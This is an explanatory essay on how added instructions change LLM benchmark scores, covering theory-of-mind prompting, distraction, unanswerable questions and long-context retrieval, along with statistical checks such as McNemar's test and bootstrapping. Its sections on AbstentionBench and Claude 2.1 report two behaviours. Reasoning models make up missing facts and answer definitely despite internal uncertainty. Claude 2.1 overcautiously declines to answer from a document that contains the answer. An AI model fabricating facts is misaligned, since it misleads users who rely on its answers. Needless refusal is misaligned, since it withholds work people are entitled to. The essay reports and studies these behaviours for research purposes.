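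The idea came from a test in which Jeon and Lee inserted a phrase such as "Liam does not know that", naming the relevant character, before each event that the character hadn't perceived. False-belief accuracy rose substantially, and no model's true-belief accuracy fell. The insertions gave the model an intermediate result, much like a mental-state reminder. With PICTURE, the model has to produce these statements itself.

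In the main experiment, Jeon and Lee ran Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o on BigToM, ToMi and FANToM. On false-belief questions, PICTURE scored an average of 7.3 points above the best competing prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, in percent:

| Prompt | BigToM, false / true belief | ToMi, false / true belief | FANToM, false / true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
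| Question only | 88.6 / 95.8 | 80.2 / 64.2 | 52.5 / 89.0 |
| Chain of thought | 90.2 / 97.5 | 83.3 / 70.5 | 76.8 / 85.4 |
| SimToM | 91.5 / 92.2 | 88.1 / 72.2 | 79.6 / 84.5 |
| PICTURE | 96.5 / 98.1 | 90.5 / 91.1 | 91.5 / 79.6 |

On BigToM and ToMi, GPT-4o improved on both false-belief and true-belief questions, so a greater tendency to answer that people don't know things can't fully explain the gains. The true-belief scores on ToMi look somewhat too high to be consistent with the overall scores in the same paper, but PICTURE leads by a wide margin either way. On FANToM, GPT-4o gained 39 points on false-belief questions and lost 9 on true-belief ones, so part of that gain may come from answering "unaware" more often.

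PICTURE also helped three newer small models. Qwen3-8B's false-belief accuracy on BigToM rose from 61.3 percent with no help to 74.3 with SimToM and 95.0 with PICTURE. For Gemma3-12B, SimToM lowered the score from 75.8 to 67.8, while PICTURE raised it to 93.1.

In the 50 questions that Jeon and Lee checked by hand, GPT-3.5-Turbo with PICTURE treated an event that a character knew about as unknown to them in 6 percent and made the reverse mistake in 2 percent. Its reasoning isn't always coherent. In the story about the raisins, it wrote that Amaury was aware of the swap, then that he hadn't noticed it, before giving the right answer.

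The procedure covers only one character's knowledge, which is a problem when the question involves two. In another ToMi story, Logan moves some broccoli after Lucas has left, and the question is where Logan thinks Lucas will search. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly listed the move among the things Logan knew, but its reasoning left out what Lucas knew about the move, and it chose the new location. SimToM would have the same problem, because a correct filter for Logan would leave the move in the story.

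### Changing the wording of the question

If a procedure works only in its original wording, its success may come from a lucky choice of words. To check for this, Jeon and Lee replaced PICTURE's question about the character's knowledge with other sentences and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested these replacements only on ToMi and only with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the sentences in it use Liam as an example name.

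| Sentence in the prompt | False-belief questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six ways of asking what the character does and doesn't know | 82.3 to 83.5 | 74.1 to 77.5 |
| "Completely ignore what Liam thinks." | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| "Output the incorrect answer for Liam's perspective." | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 57.2 | 69.4 |
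| For comparison: SimToM | 81.0 | 72.6 |

The six instructive versions differ by little more than a point, so the exact wording hardly matters as long as the model has to state what the character knows. All six beat SimToM, but the weakest does so by only 1.3 points, or about five of the 400 false-belief questions.

The sentences about the weather and the restaurant are controls. They keep the rules and the request for step-by-step reasoning, so the gap of about 25 points on false-belief questions must come from the question about knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result from Wilf and colleagues, in which chain of thought with the rules had already reached 78.8 percent. The model may have changed between the two studies, because with the same chain-of-thought prompt and the same ToMi questions, Wilf and colleagues measured 34.0 percent on false-belief items for GPT-3.5-Turbo,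 while Jeon and Lee measured 55.3 percent.

False-belief questions are 40 percent of the set, so a 25-point gain on them should raise the overall score by 10 points. The overall score rose by only 3 to 8 points compared with the control prompts, which suggests that the instructive versions somewhat lowered accuracy on true-belief questions. Jeon and Lee don't report true-belief scores separately for this test.

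The model scored lower with the misleading sentences than with the instructive ones, but far higher than with the irrelevant ones. It scored 19 points higher when told to ignore what Liam thinks than when given the remark about the restaurant. Any mention of Liam's thoughts, even an instruction to disregard them, may be enough to suggest that they might differ from the facts.

### Writing the start of the answer

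*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) uses a simpler procedure called Shoes-of-Others prefilling. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. For the radish story, the answer would begin "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes." A good continuation would mention that Liam saw the radish in the crate and left before Owen moved it. The opening contains no rules and doesn't mention knowledge, so the model has to work out what being in Liam's shoes involves.

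Shinoda and colleagues wanted a method for stories in which nothing moves, so they tested it on ToMATO, a set of 5,400 questions about conversations, and 2,400 questions from the English part of ToMBench, rather than on ToMi. Both sets cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, with four options per question. On questions about one person's mental state, prefilling raised Llama-3-8B's score from 54.9 to 67.5 percent on ToMATO and from 49.2 to 59.2 percent on ToMBench. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B gained between 1.7 and 2.8 points.

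Part of this improvement comes from reasoning before answering. When the prefilled opening was "Let's think step-by-step", Llama-3-8B reached 64.0 percent on ToMATO. Across the three models and two benchmarks, models scored 2.5 to 6.7 points higher with the opening about shoes than with this generic one. More reasoning isn't a dependable substitute in newer models either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series, and the non-reasoning model scored higher on ToMATO in every comparison.

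ToMATO also has questions about what one person believes about another's mental state, and for these Shinoda and colleagues report true and false beliefs separately. Accuracy is again in percent:

| Start of the answer | Mistral-7B, false / true belief | Llama-3-8B, false / true belief | Llama-3-70B, false / true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prefilled | 46.2 / 60.9 | 32.8 / 43.8 | 62.7 / 74.9 |
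| "Let's think step-by-step." | 49.4 / 61.2 | 51.2 / 59.8 | 65.9 / 76.3 |
| "Let's put ourselves in [name]'s shoes." | 50.5 / 60.8 | 50.6 / 61.5 | 67.0 / 79.3 |

Only Mistral-7B gained more on false-belief questions, though they describe the method itself as more effective for false beliefs. Each Llama model gained almost equally on both kinds of question. These even gains count in the method's favor, because a general bias toward one kind of answer would have raised scores on one kind of question and lowered them on the other.

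Putting the same sentence in the prompt instead of the answer was less reliable. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score on ToMBench from 49.2 to 46.0 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 60.2 to 56.3. Shinoda and colleagues couldn't test prefilling on OpenAI's models, which don't allow it.

Some of these differences probably reflect answer format more than theory of mind. When Llama-3-8B's answer began with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8 to 29.4 percent. With "in shoes of others", it fell to 16.2 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the opening needs the character's name. But omitting the name shouldn't push accuracy below chance, so many of the answers may have lacked an option letter that the scoring program could read.

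In their 2025 preprint, Shinoda and colleagues attribute the gains to the opening about shoes producing reasoning that better matches the final answer. They had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of responses. Most comparisons were ties, and in the rest it usually favored the opening about shoes. But for Llama-3-70B on ToMBench, it favored the generic opening slightly more often, even though the opening about shoes scored 6.7 points higher. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains either, since Llama-3-8B averaged 125 tokens on ToMBench with the opening about shoes and 135 with the generic one.

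### How much of the work the procedure does

Answering the question about Liam without help requires recognizing that his knowledge matters, knowing that people don't see what happens in places they have left, applying this to each event, and predicting where he will look. SimToM's prompt for ToMi supplies the first two. So a critic can fairly object that the score partly reflects the theory of mind of the people who wrote the prompt.

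The objection applies even more to SimToM's prompt for BigToM. It tells the model to check whether, according to the last sentence, the character noticed the unexpected event. If so, the model should copy the story unchanged; if not, it should keep only the sentences before the event. This works because BigToM's stories follow a template, and it reduces perspective-taking to reading one sentence.

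Jeon and Lee have a related objection to hiding events. In the Stroop test, people see a color word such as "blue" printed in red ink and have to name the ink color. The test is hard because people have to resist reading out the word, so changing the word to "red" first would remove the difficulty being tested. Similarly, once Owen's move is hidden, the radish has only one location, and a model can name it without understanding beliefs. When Wilf and colleagues had people do the filtering, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 96 percent of false-belief questions right on both benchmarks. They take this as a sign that models with human-level perspective-taking could nearly solve these tests. But the people had already done the perspective-taking, so the model was mostly doing reading comprehension.

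Defenders of these methods can reply that the model normally does the filtering itself and must repeat every step for each story. The instructions don't include the fact that Liam left before the radish moved. The same instructions should lead to "crate" in this story and to "bottle" in one where he stays to watch. They also don't guarantee success, since Llama2-13B scored 35.5 percent on ToMi's false-belief questions with SimToM and 39.3 percent without it.

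This reply works for the steps that the model performs. A model that filters many stories correctly can evidently work out who was present for which event. But if the prompt contains the rule that people don't know what happens after they leave, a high score is no evidence that the model would have applied that rule without it. Testing that requires leaving the rule out. Jeon and Lee did so on OpenToM, another benchmark of stories about moved objects. There, PICTURE's prompt contains only a question about what the character does and doesn't know and a request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 43.9 out of 100 with no help, 59.1 with chain of thought and 85.4 with PICTURE on the simplest questions about where a character thinks an object is.

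## Whether the same kind of instruction works for other abilities

Instructions similar to the awareness hint have also changed scores outside theory of mind, but by very different amounts. One added sentence raised a model's score by 71 points on a test of finding one fact in a very long document. But when models had to count an animal's legs in an altered picture, telling them to rely on the picture hardly helped.

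### Ignoring irrelevant facts in arithmetic

School math problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With that sentence added, the model answered $96, $192 or $960, depending on the prompting method.

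The tested instruction had two sentences: "Solve grade school math problems." and "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The second directs the model's attention to the possibility of irrelevant information without revealing whether a particular problem contains any, so the model still has to work out that the shampoo doesn't matter.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. The last two columns come from 4,000 altered problems. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller questions and answer them in order.

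| Model and prompting method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Same problems, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, chain of thought with a worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Codex, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| Codex, writing a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Codex, chain of thought without an example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought with a worked example | 80.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
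| GPT-3.5, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |

The instruction helped in every row, but it recovered only 8 to 25 percent of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentence. Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved in every altered version. For Codex with chain of thought and a worked example, the instruction raised that number from 6 to 15.

They report that "Solve grade school math problems" didn't significantly improve performance on its own, so the gain came from the more specific sentence, as in SimpleToM. A worked example containing an irrelevant fact was about as effective as the instruction, and raised Codex's score from 72.4 to 76.8 percent.

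Repeated attempts helped more than either. When Codex tried each problem 20 times with chain of thought and its most common answer counted, its accuracy was 88.1 percent. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7 percent of the problems. So Codex could nearly always solve the altered problems but often failed on a given attempt, and the instruction made failure only a little less likely. The instruction also did little harm on ordinary problems, changing Codex's accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

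Both models are long out of date, and Shi and colleagues left tests on other models to future work. The 2023 scores don't show whether the instruction would help a current reasoning model, which might ignore the detail about the neighbor's shampoo without being told to.

### Recognizing that a question has no answer

Other questions contain too little information instead of too much. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. One passage says that the descendants of Vikings in France replaced the Norse religion with Catholicism. The question "What was replaced with the Norse religion?" reverses the facts and has no answer in the text.

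The baseline prompt only asked the model to answer. The main version of the instruction added "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." This directs the model's attention to whether the passage contains the answer and gives it an acceptable reply if it doesn't, but the model still has to check the passage.

Slobodkin and colleagues scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the unanswerable questions and rarely calls answerable ones unanswerable. The table gives F1 out of 100, before and after the instruction, for three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The second column shows the F1 a model would get by replying "unanswerable" every time, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

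| Source of the questions | Always "unanswerable" | Flan-T5 | Flan-UL2 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.7 | 37.3 → 91.5 | 46.3 → 92.3 | 43.9 → 85.4 |
| Natural Questions | 81.6 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 21.8 → 85.3 |
| MuSiQue | 57.4 | 8.2 → 74.7 | 6.8 → 67.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |

These gains of 37 to 80 points may overstate the improvement, because a model could have made almost the same gain on Natural Questions by rejecting every question. The models still answered most of the answerable questions, judging by a separate F1 score for the wording of their answers, which fell by 1.5 to 15.9 points on those questions. The share of all questions with exactly the right response is a fairer measure. It rose by 10 to 51 points, still far more than in arithmetic.

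The wording of the instruction mattered too. On a small development set, Slobodkin and colleagues compared it with "If you don't know the answer, reply 'IDK'". OPT-IML gave the right response to 82 percent of the SQuAD questions with the original wording and to 59 percent with this one. "Cannot be answered based on the passage" states the exact test that the model should apply, whereas "don't know" leaves it free to answer from general knowledge or a guess. (For MuSiQue they used a third wording, "If there is no correct answer, reply 'N/A'", because it had worked better there.)

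Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The scoring program counted a reply as a refusal only if it matched one of a list of phrases, such as "unknown" and "no answer". It would have counted a refusal with different wording as an answer, and the instruction gave the model one of the listed phrases to use.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having a language model judge whether each response declined to give a definite answer. The judge was right on 88 percent of a sample that people had labeled. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and includes questions about unsolved problems, questions with false premises and questions that leave out something essential. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

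The 20 models in the study, which include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, still often answered unanswerable questions like this one. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at declining such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models declined 24 percent less often on average. They often made up the missing fact. Some expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it.

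An instruction also helped here. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model shouldn't give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models declined more of the unanswerable questions without rejecting many more answerable ones. But the prompt didn't solve the problem, and the researchers doubt that it improves the model's reasoning about uncertainty. Their newest models date from early 2025, so the study can't show how often the frontier models of 2026 make this mistake.

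### Finding one sentence in a long document

A model can also be too ready to say that a text contains no answer. In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt tested Claude 2.1, which could read about 500 pages at once. He took a long collection of Paul Graham's essays about startups and added the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". When he asked Claude for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, it often replied that the essay "does not provide a definitive answer".

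The following month, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* that starting the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised the score from 27 to 98 percent.

This opening has the model find the relevant sentence before answering. It also implies that such a sentence exists, which makes it hard for the model to reply that the document has no answer, its usual mistake in this test. The post reports no trials with documents that lacked the sentence. With such a document, the same opening could lead Claude to quote something useless and answer from it.

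Anthropic attributes the low baseline score to reluctance rather than poor memory. It had trained Claude 2.1 to avoid claims that a document doesn't support, and a remark about sandwiches looks out of place in an essay about startups. As evidence, Anthropic asked about a sentence that was originally in one of the essays, about what the author did a few hours before Yahoo bought his company. Claude found the answer wherever the essay appeared in the document, with the same prompt as before.

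The evidence for this explanation seems slightly inconsistent. According to the post, the new opening also improved results on the Yahoo question, to between 90 and 95 percent, but Claude had already answered that question correctly in every position. Still, a model with a poor memory for long documents could hardly have scored 98 percent with the same document and question. Claude also had some reason for caution, because the inserted sentence gives one person's opinion about the "best" thing to do, while the question asks for the most fun thing. A careful reader might hesitate to treat one as the answer to the other.

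Anthropic later gave similar advice that anyone can use in a prompt. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, reports that Anthropic recommends having Claude extract direct quotes from a long document before replying. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, whose sample code uses Claude Opus 5.5, still has a section on long documents. A newer Claude wouldn't necessarily score 27 percent without such advice, and a model that already finds the sentence most of the time can't gain 71 points.

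### Looking at the picture instead of remembering

Instructions did much less for models that answer questions about images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with prompts such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

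With the original pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and only 2 percent for animals' legs. The 17 percent includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50 percent. The average over the other six kinds of picture is about 11 percent. About three-quarters of all answers matched what is normally true of the object, such as four legs for a dog.

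Vo and colleagues then told the models to double-check their answers, or to rely exclusively on details in the image, and report that this improved accuracy only marginally. The first instruction would fit any task, but the second directs attention to exactly the right place. One version of the baseline question had also already named the ability, since it began with the word "count".

Examples didn't help either. When the prompt showed altered pictures, such as one of a puma with five legs, along with the correct answers, some of the reasoning models produced output questioning whether the examples were valid. In arithmetic, by contrast, a worked example containing an irrelevant fact helped about as much as the instruction.

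Changing the picture had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent, while the share of answers that matched the usual fact fell about twice as much, from 76 to 35 percent. Many of the answers that no longer matched the usual fact were therefore still wrong, which suggests that the models also count poorly.

The models' perfect scores on the original pictures don't rule this out. A model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog by recognizing the dog, without counting its legs. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent on the benchmark, so it isn't trivial, but most of them scored far higher than the models.

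Vo and colleagues found similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with more reasoning to a peak of about 40 percent, then fell. o4-mini did better the longer it used tools to crop or enlarge the picture, but it used them on only 30 percent of the questions. A newer model that routinely examines pictures this way might do better, with or without an instruction.

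### Telling people which skill to show

Naming a skill can also fail with people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 188 people aged 18 to 25 online to measure their conflict resolution and project management. Each person had conversations of about 30 minutes with three AI teammates while working on a science task or preparing for a debate.

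Half of the participants received no extra instruction. The others read that they were "asked to pay particular attention to your role in" one of the two skills. This names the skill and directs attention to it, but doesn't explain how to use it. Globerson and colleagues then checked whether a conversation contained enough evidence for a rater to score the skill at all. The instruction had no significant effect on this for either skill, with every p-value above 0.6. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the instruction had no effect.)

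Changing the teammates' behavior did increase the share of conversations that could support a score. In some conversations, a language model controlled all three teammates and steered the discussion toward one of the skills, for example by starting a disagreement and keeping it going. When it steered toward conflict resolution, 85 percent of the conversations could support a score for that skill, and when it steered toward project management, 92 percent could. Both percentages were significantly higher than when the teammates acted independently.

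This is probably because people can't show how they resolve a conflict if everyone agrees, however carefully they have read the instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether naming a skill improves performance. The test measured how often the skill became visible, not how well people used it. It also divided 373 conversations among several conditions, so it could have missed a small effect. Its subjects were human, so the result can't be combined with those for models.

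### Why some gains are large and others small

These differences may arise because the baseline prompt leaves the task unclear, the model has a strong habitual answer, or the model lacks the skill. None of the studies varied these factors separately, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| What the test requires | Kind of help | Effect | Likely obstacle without help |
|---|---|---|---|
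| Spotting unanswerable questions (2023 models) | Direction of attention, with an acceptable reply | 37 to 80 points of F1 | Unclear task |
| Finding one sentence in a long document | Procedure | 71 points | Unclear task and a habit of caution |
| Ignoring irrelevant facts in arithmetic | Direction of attention | 0.4 to 5.4 points | Habit of using every number |
| Counting in altered pictures | Direction of attention | Marginal | Strong habit and poor counting |
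| Showing a teamwork skill (people) | Name and direction of attention | Not significant | No occasion to show it |

The two largest effects came from tests in which the model could reasonably misjudge what the tester wanted. A question about a passage normally implies that the passage answers it, while someone who asks about San Francisco may or may not want an answer taken from a stray remark about sandwiches. In both tests, the added words made clear what the tester wanted, and the model could then use a skill it already had. They made the model more likely to report that there was no answer in the first test and less likely in the second. This is the easiest kind of change for an instruction to make, because the model only has to alter its policy for when to answer.

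By contrast, a request to count an animal's legs is already clear. An instruction can't make it clearer, so it has to overcome the habit itself, and here it failed. Arithmetic is an intermediate case. The problem about Maria's soap has only one sensible reading, but a model trained on many school problems may treat every number as relevant, and the instruction adds the information that some may not be. SimpleToM's behavior question is also clear, yet the awareness hint raised scores by about 20 points, so a large gain doesn't require an unclear task.

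*AbstentionBench* complicates the explanation further. The question about the dog's medicine can't sensibly be read as asking for an invented weight, yet reasoning models made up missing facts of this kind. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite, correct answers. If so, the obstacle in this case is largely a habit, which their system prompt weakened but did not remove.

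The kind of help doesn't explain the ranking by itself, since instructions that directed the model's attention produced both very large and very small effects. But the studies used different models, measures and instructions, and some baselines left much more room for improvement than others. A fair comparison would hold these fixed and change one obstacle at a time.

For unanswerable questions, a tester could offer "the passage doesn't say" as an option both with and without the instruction. If most of the gain then disappeared, the instruction had mainly clarified the task. For leg counting, a tester could check whether errors come from habit or missing skill by showing the model an invented creature that has no usual number of legs. A model that counts those legs correctly but answers "four" for a five-legged dog has the skill and is following a habit. A model that fails on both probably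 can't count legs reliably, and reminding it to look at the picture won't fix that.

Vo and colleagues ran something close to this second test, using grids of dots and tally marks they had designed themselves so the models couldn't have memorized them. The models correctly counted the marks in the one odd cell only 22 percent of the time. But more than half of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells, so even on these grids the models had a habitual answer to fall back on.

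## Checking that a gain is not chance, wording or a shift towards one answer

These explanations apply only if the content of the instruction changed the score. A tester should first rule out three simpler causes. The difference may be luck, any other added text might have had the same effect, or the model may have started to favor one answer. SimpleToM is a good benchmark for illustrating these checks because its results include both a small change and a large one. GPT-4o's score on behavior questions fell by 2.2 points with the vague system prompt about mental states and rose by 19.1 points with the awareness hint.

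### Could the difference be chance?

The stories in a benchmark are a sample of all the stories its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. Gu and colleagues therefore give a 95 percent interval for each score. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each based on n stories, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

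For the vague prompt, p₁ is 0.495, p₂ is 0.473 and n is 1,147, which gives a margin of 4.1 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 1.9, so the prompt may have had no effect. For the awareness hint, the margin is 3.9 points and the plausible range is a rise of 15.2 to 23.0 points, so chance can't explain the gain.

However, this formula is meant for scores from two different sets of stories, and GPT-4o answered the same 1,147 stories both times. A model tends to get an easy story right under both prompts and a hard one wrong under both. An unusually easy set of stories therefore raises both scores and has little effect on the difference, so the formula usually gives too wide a margin.

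McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It uses only the stories where the prompt made a difference to whether the answer was right. Let b be the number of stories that changed from wrong to right, and c the number that changed from right to wrong. If the prompt has no real effect, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would come up less than 5 percent of the time by chance. (If fewer than about 25 stories changed, it is better to calculate how often a fair coin, tossed b + c times, would give such an uneven split.) The margin of error for the difference also depends on these counts:

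1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

GPT-4o's fall of 2.2 points is a net loss of about 25 stories. If 40 stories changed from wrong to right and 65 from right to wrong, the statistic is 6.0 and the margin is 1.7 points, so the vague prompt probably lowered the score. If the numbers were 200 and 225, the statistic is 1.5 and the margin is 3.5 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Both cases give the same two accuracy scores. The fall would be significant if no more than about 160 stories changed in total, but Gu and colleagues don't report how many changed.

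The missing counts don't matter for the awareness hint, which had a net gain of 219 stories. Even if as many stories as possible had changed, 579 for the better and 360 for the worse, the statistic would be 51.

Gu and colleagues used a paired analysis to compare types of question rather than prompts. They drew 1,147 stories at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. This method, called a bootstrap, works just as well for comparing two prompts.

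For Llama-3.1-8B, the bootstrap interval for how far judgment accuracy exceeded behavior accuracy was 12.1 to 20.0 points. Gu and colleagues report that the model got only the judgment question right in 33 percent of stories and only the behavior question right in 17 percent. Those two figures and the formula above give almost the same interval, so readers can calculate it themselves if a tester publishes b and c. Pairing didn't narrow the interval here because the model's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Answers to the same question under two prompts will usually agree much more often.

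Even the paired methods wrongly treat the stories as independent. The 1,147 stories involve only 319 objects, or about 3.6 stories per object, and some differ only in how bad the hidden fact is. If a model treated every story about the same object alike, the set would give only about as much information as 319 independent stories, and the margins would nearly double. The gain from the awareness hint would still be much larger than its margin, but a gain of 5 points might not be. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related stories in the bootstrap.

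Some models' answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Gu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 where possible, but GPT-5 has to run at 1. With such a model, it helps to run the baseline twice to see how many answers change by chance.

### Would other words have done the same?

A significant difference shows that two prompts have different effects, but not why. The factory-worker description raised GPT-4o's behavior score by 6.3 points, which is more than the unpaired margin of 4.1. The gain therefore passes the test for chance, but the description has nothing to do with what Mary knows about her chips.

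In 2022, Webson and Pavlick reported that models learning a task from a few examples often learned just as fast with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone, such as spacing and separators, could change accuracy considerably.

The most direct way to check whether an instruction's content matters is to compare it with a control prompt. The control should have about the same length, position and tone as the instruction and call for the same kind of answer. For the awareness hint, a tester could use "think carefully about how each sentence is worded and punctuated," which also calls for careful thought but doesn't mention what anyone knows. If the hint scores 69 percent and this control scores 50, the gain comes from the hint's content. If the control scores 65, most of the gain comes from something else.

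One control isn't enough, because different controls give different scores. When Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to imitate each of five people, including the factory worker, its behavior scores ranged from 47.6 to 55.8 percent. It scored 47.3 percent with the vague prompt, just below that range, and 68.6 percent with the awareness hint, almost 13 points above it. On judgment questions, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was a partner at a law firm raised its score by 7.1 points, more than three times the gain from the vague prompt. These descriptions are imperfect controls, because a clinical psychologist, for example, might well be expected to think about other people's minds. The remarks about the weather and a restaurant that Jeon and Lee used to test PICTURE are better controls, because they don't mention people.

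The tester should also vary the wording of the instruction, as Jeon and Lee did. "Keep in mind what each person knows and doesn't know" and "consider which facts each person has and which they lack" mean the same as the awareness hint. If all of them raise the score by about 20 points, the gain comes from the idea they share. The paraphrases have to keep the meaning. "Consider what each person can see" changes it by adding a clue about how people come to know things.

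*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the variation earlier studies reported among prompts with the same meaning comes from how the answers were scored. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 12 versions of each prompt and ran seven models on six benchmarks. The versions differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. This was with log-likelihood scoring, in which the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as its answer. When the models instead wrote out an answer and another language model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation was only half a point for Gemma-2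 and 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B.

On a set of math problems, Hua and colleagues used a program instead of a judge to recognize different ways of writing the same expression, and the results were about as stable. The comparison on ARC-Challenge changes more than the scoring, because a model that writes its answer can explain its choice on the way, which may help it.

Hua and colleagues found that wording can change whether a model answers a question correctly. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73 percent of the questions, the 12 versions of the prompt either all led to a right answer or all led to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was only 52 percent. Average scores can still stay stable, because answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. This is another reason to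 report b and c as well as the difference between them.

Gains of around 20 points from the awareness hint are much too large to be ordinary variation between paraphrases. But the standard deviation of 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC is probably too low for SimpleToM. Llama-3.1-8B gets 83 percent of the ARC questions right, so few of its answers are close calls, whereas GPT-4o's baseline on behavior questions is near 50 percent. GPT-4o's behavior scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points across the five descriptions of a person.

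### Picking the best of several prompts

A tester who tries several wordings and reports only the best score can mistake chance for a gain. Suppose a tester writes ten instructions, each with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and tries each on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average, so the best one will be around 65 percent. If the baseline is a single prompt that also has a true accuracy of 60 percent, the tester will on average report a gain of about 5 points that doesn't exist.

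If all ten prompts use the same questions, the scores won't be fully independent, since an easy set raises all of them together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, this reduces the inflation to √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent scores. The table shows the inflation in percentage points for a true accuracy of 60 percent.

| Correlation between the prompts' scores | 200 questions | 1,147 questions |
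|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Gu and colleagues describe an extensive search over combinations of hints, reminders and chain of thought. The best combination raised GPT-4o's behavior score from 49.5 to 93.5 percent. With 1,147 stories and accuracy near 93.5 percent, picking the best of ten prompts would add only about 1 point by chance, so the search can't explain much of the gain. Chance gains from picking the best prompt are a bigger problem for a tester with 200 questions who is looking for an effect of 3 or 4 points.

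The usual remedy is to choose the best prompt on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. The baseline prompt should be chosen the same way, because a carefully tuned instruction will often beat a baseline that the tester wrote quickly. Even then, the prompt that scores highest may not be the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how variability in an evaluation affects its ranking of prompts.

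### When every correct answer is "unaware"

Control prompts and paraphrases don't rule out response bias, a tendency to favour one kind of answer. The correct answer in SimpleToM always depends on someone being unaware, so the awareness hint could raise the score just by leading GPT-4o to assume that people don't know things. Any good paraphrase of the hint could have the same effect, and a control prompt about punctuation wouldn't reveal it.

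Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because, they argue, when a character knows the facts, a model can predict the right action from the facts alone, so its answer doesn't show whether it considered the character's beliefs. This is true of a true-belief story on its own, but such stories are still useful as a check on false-belief ones.

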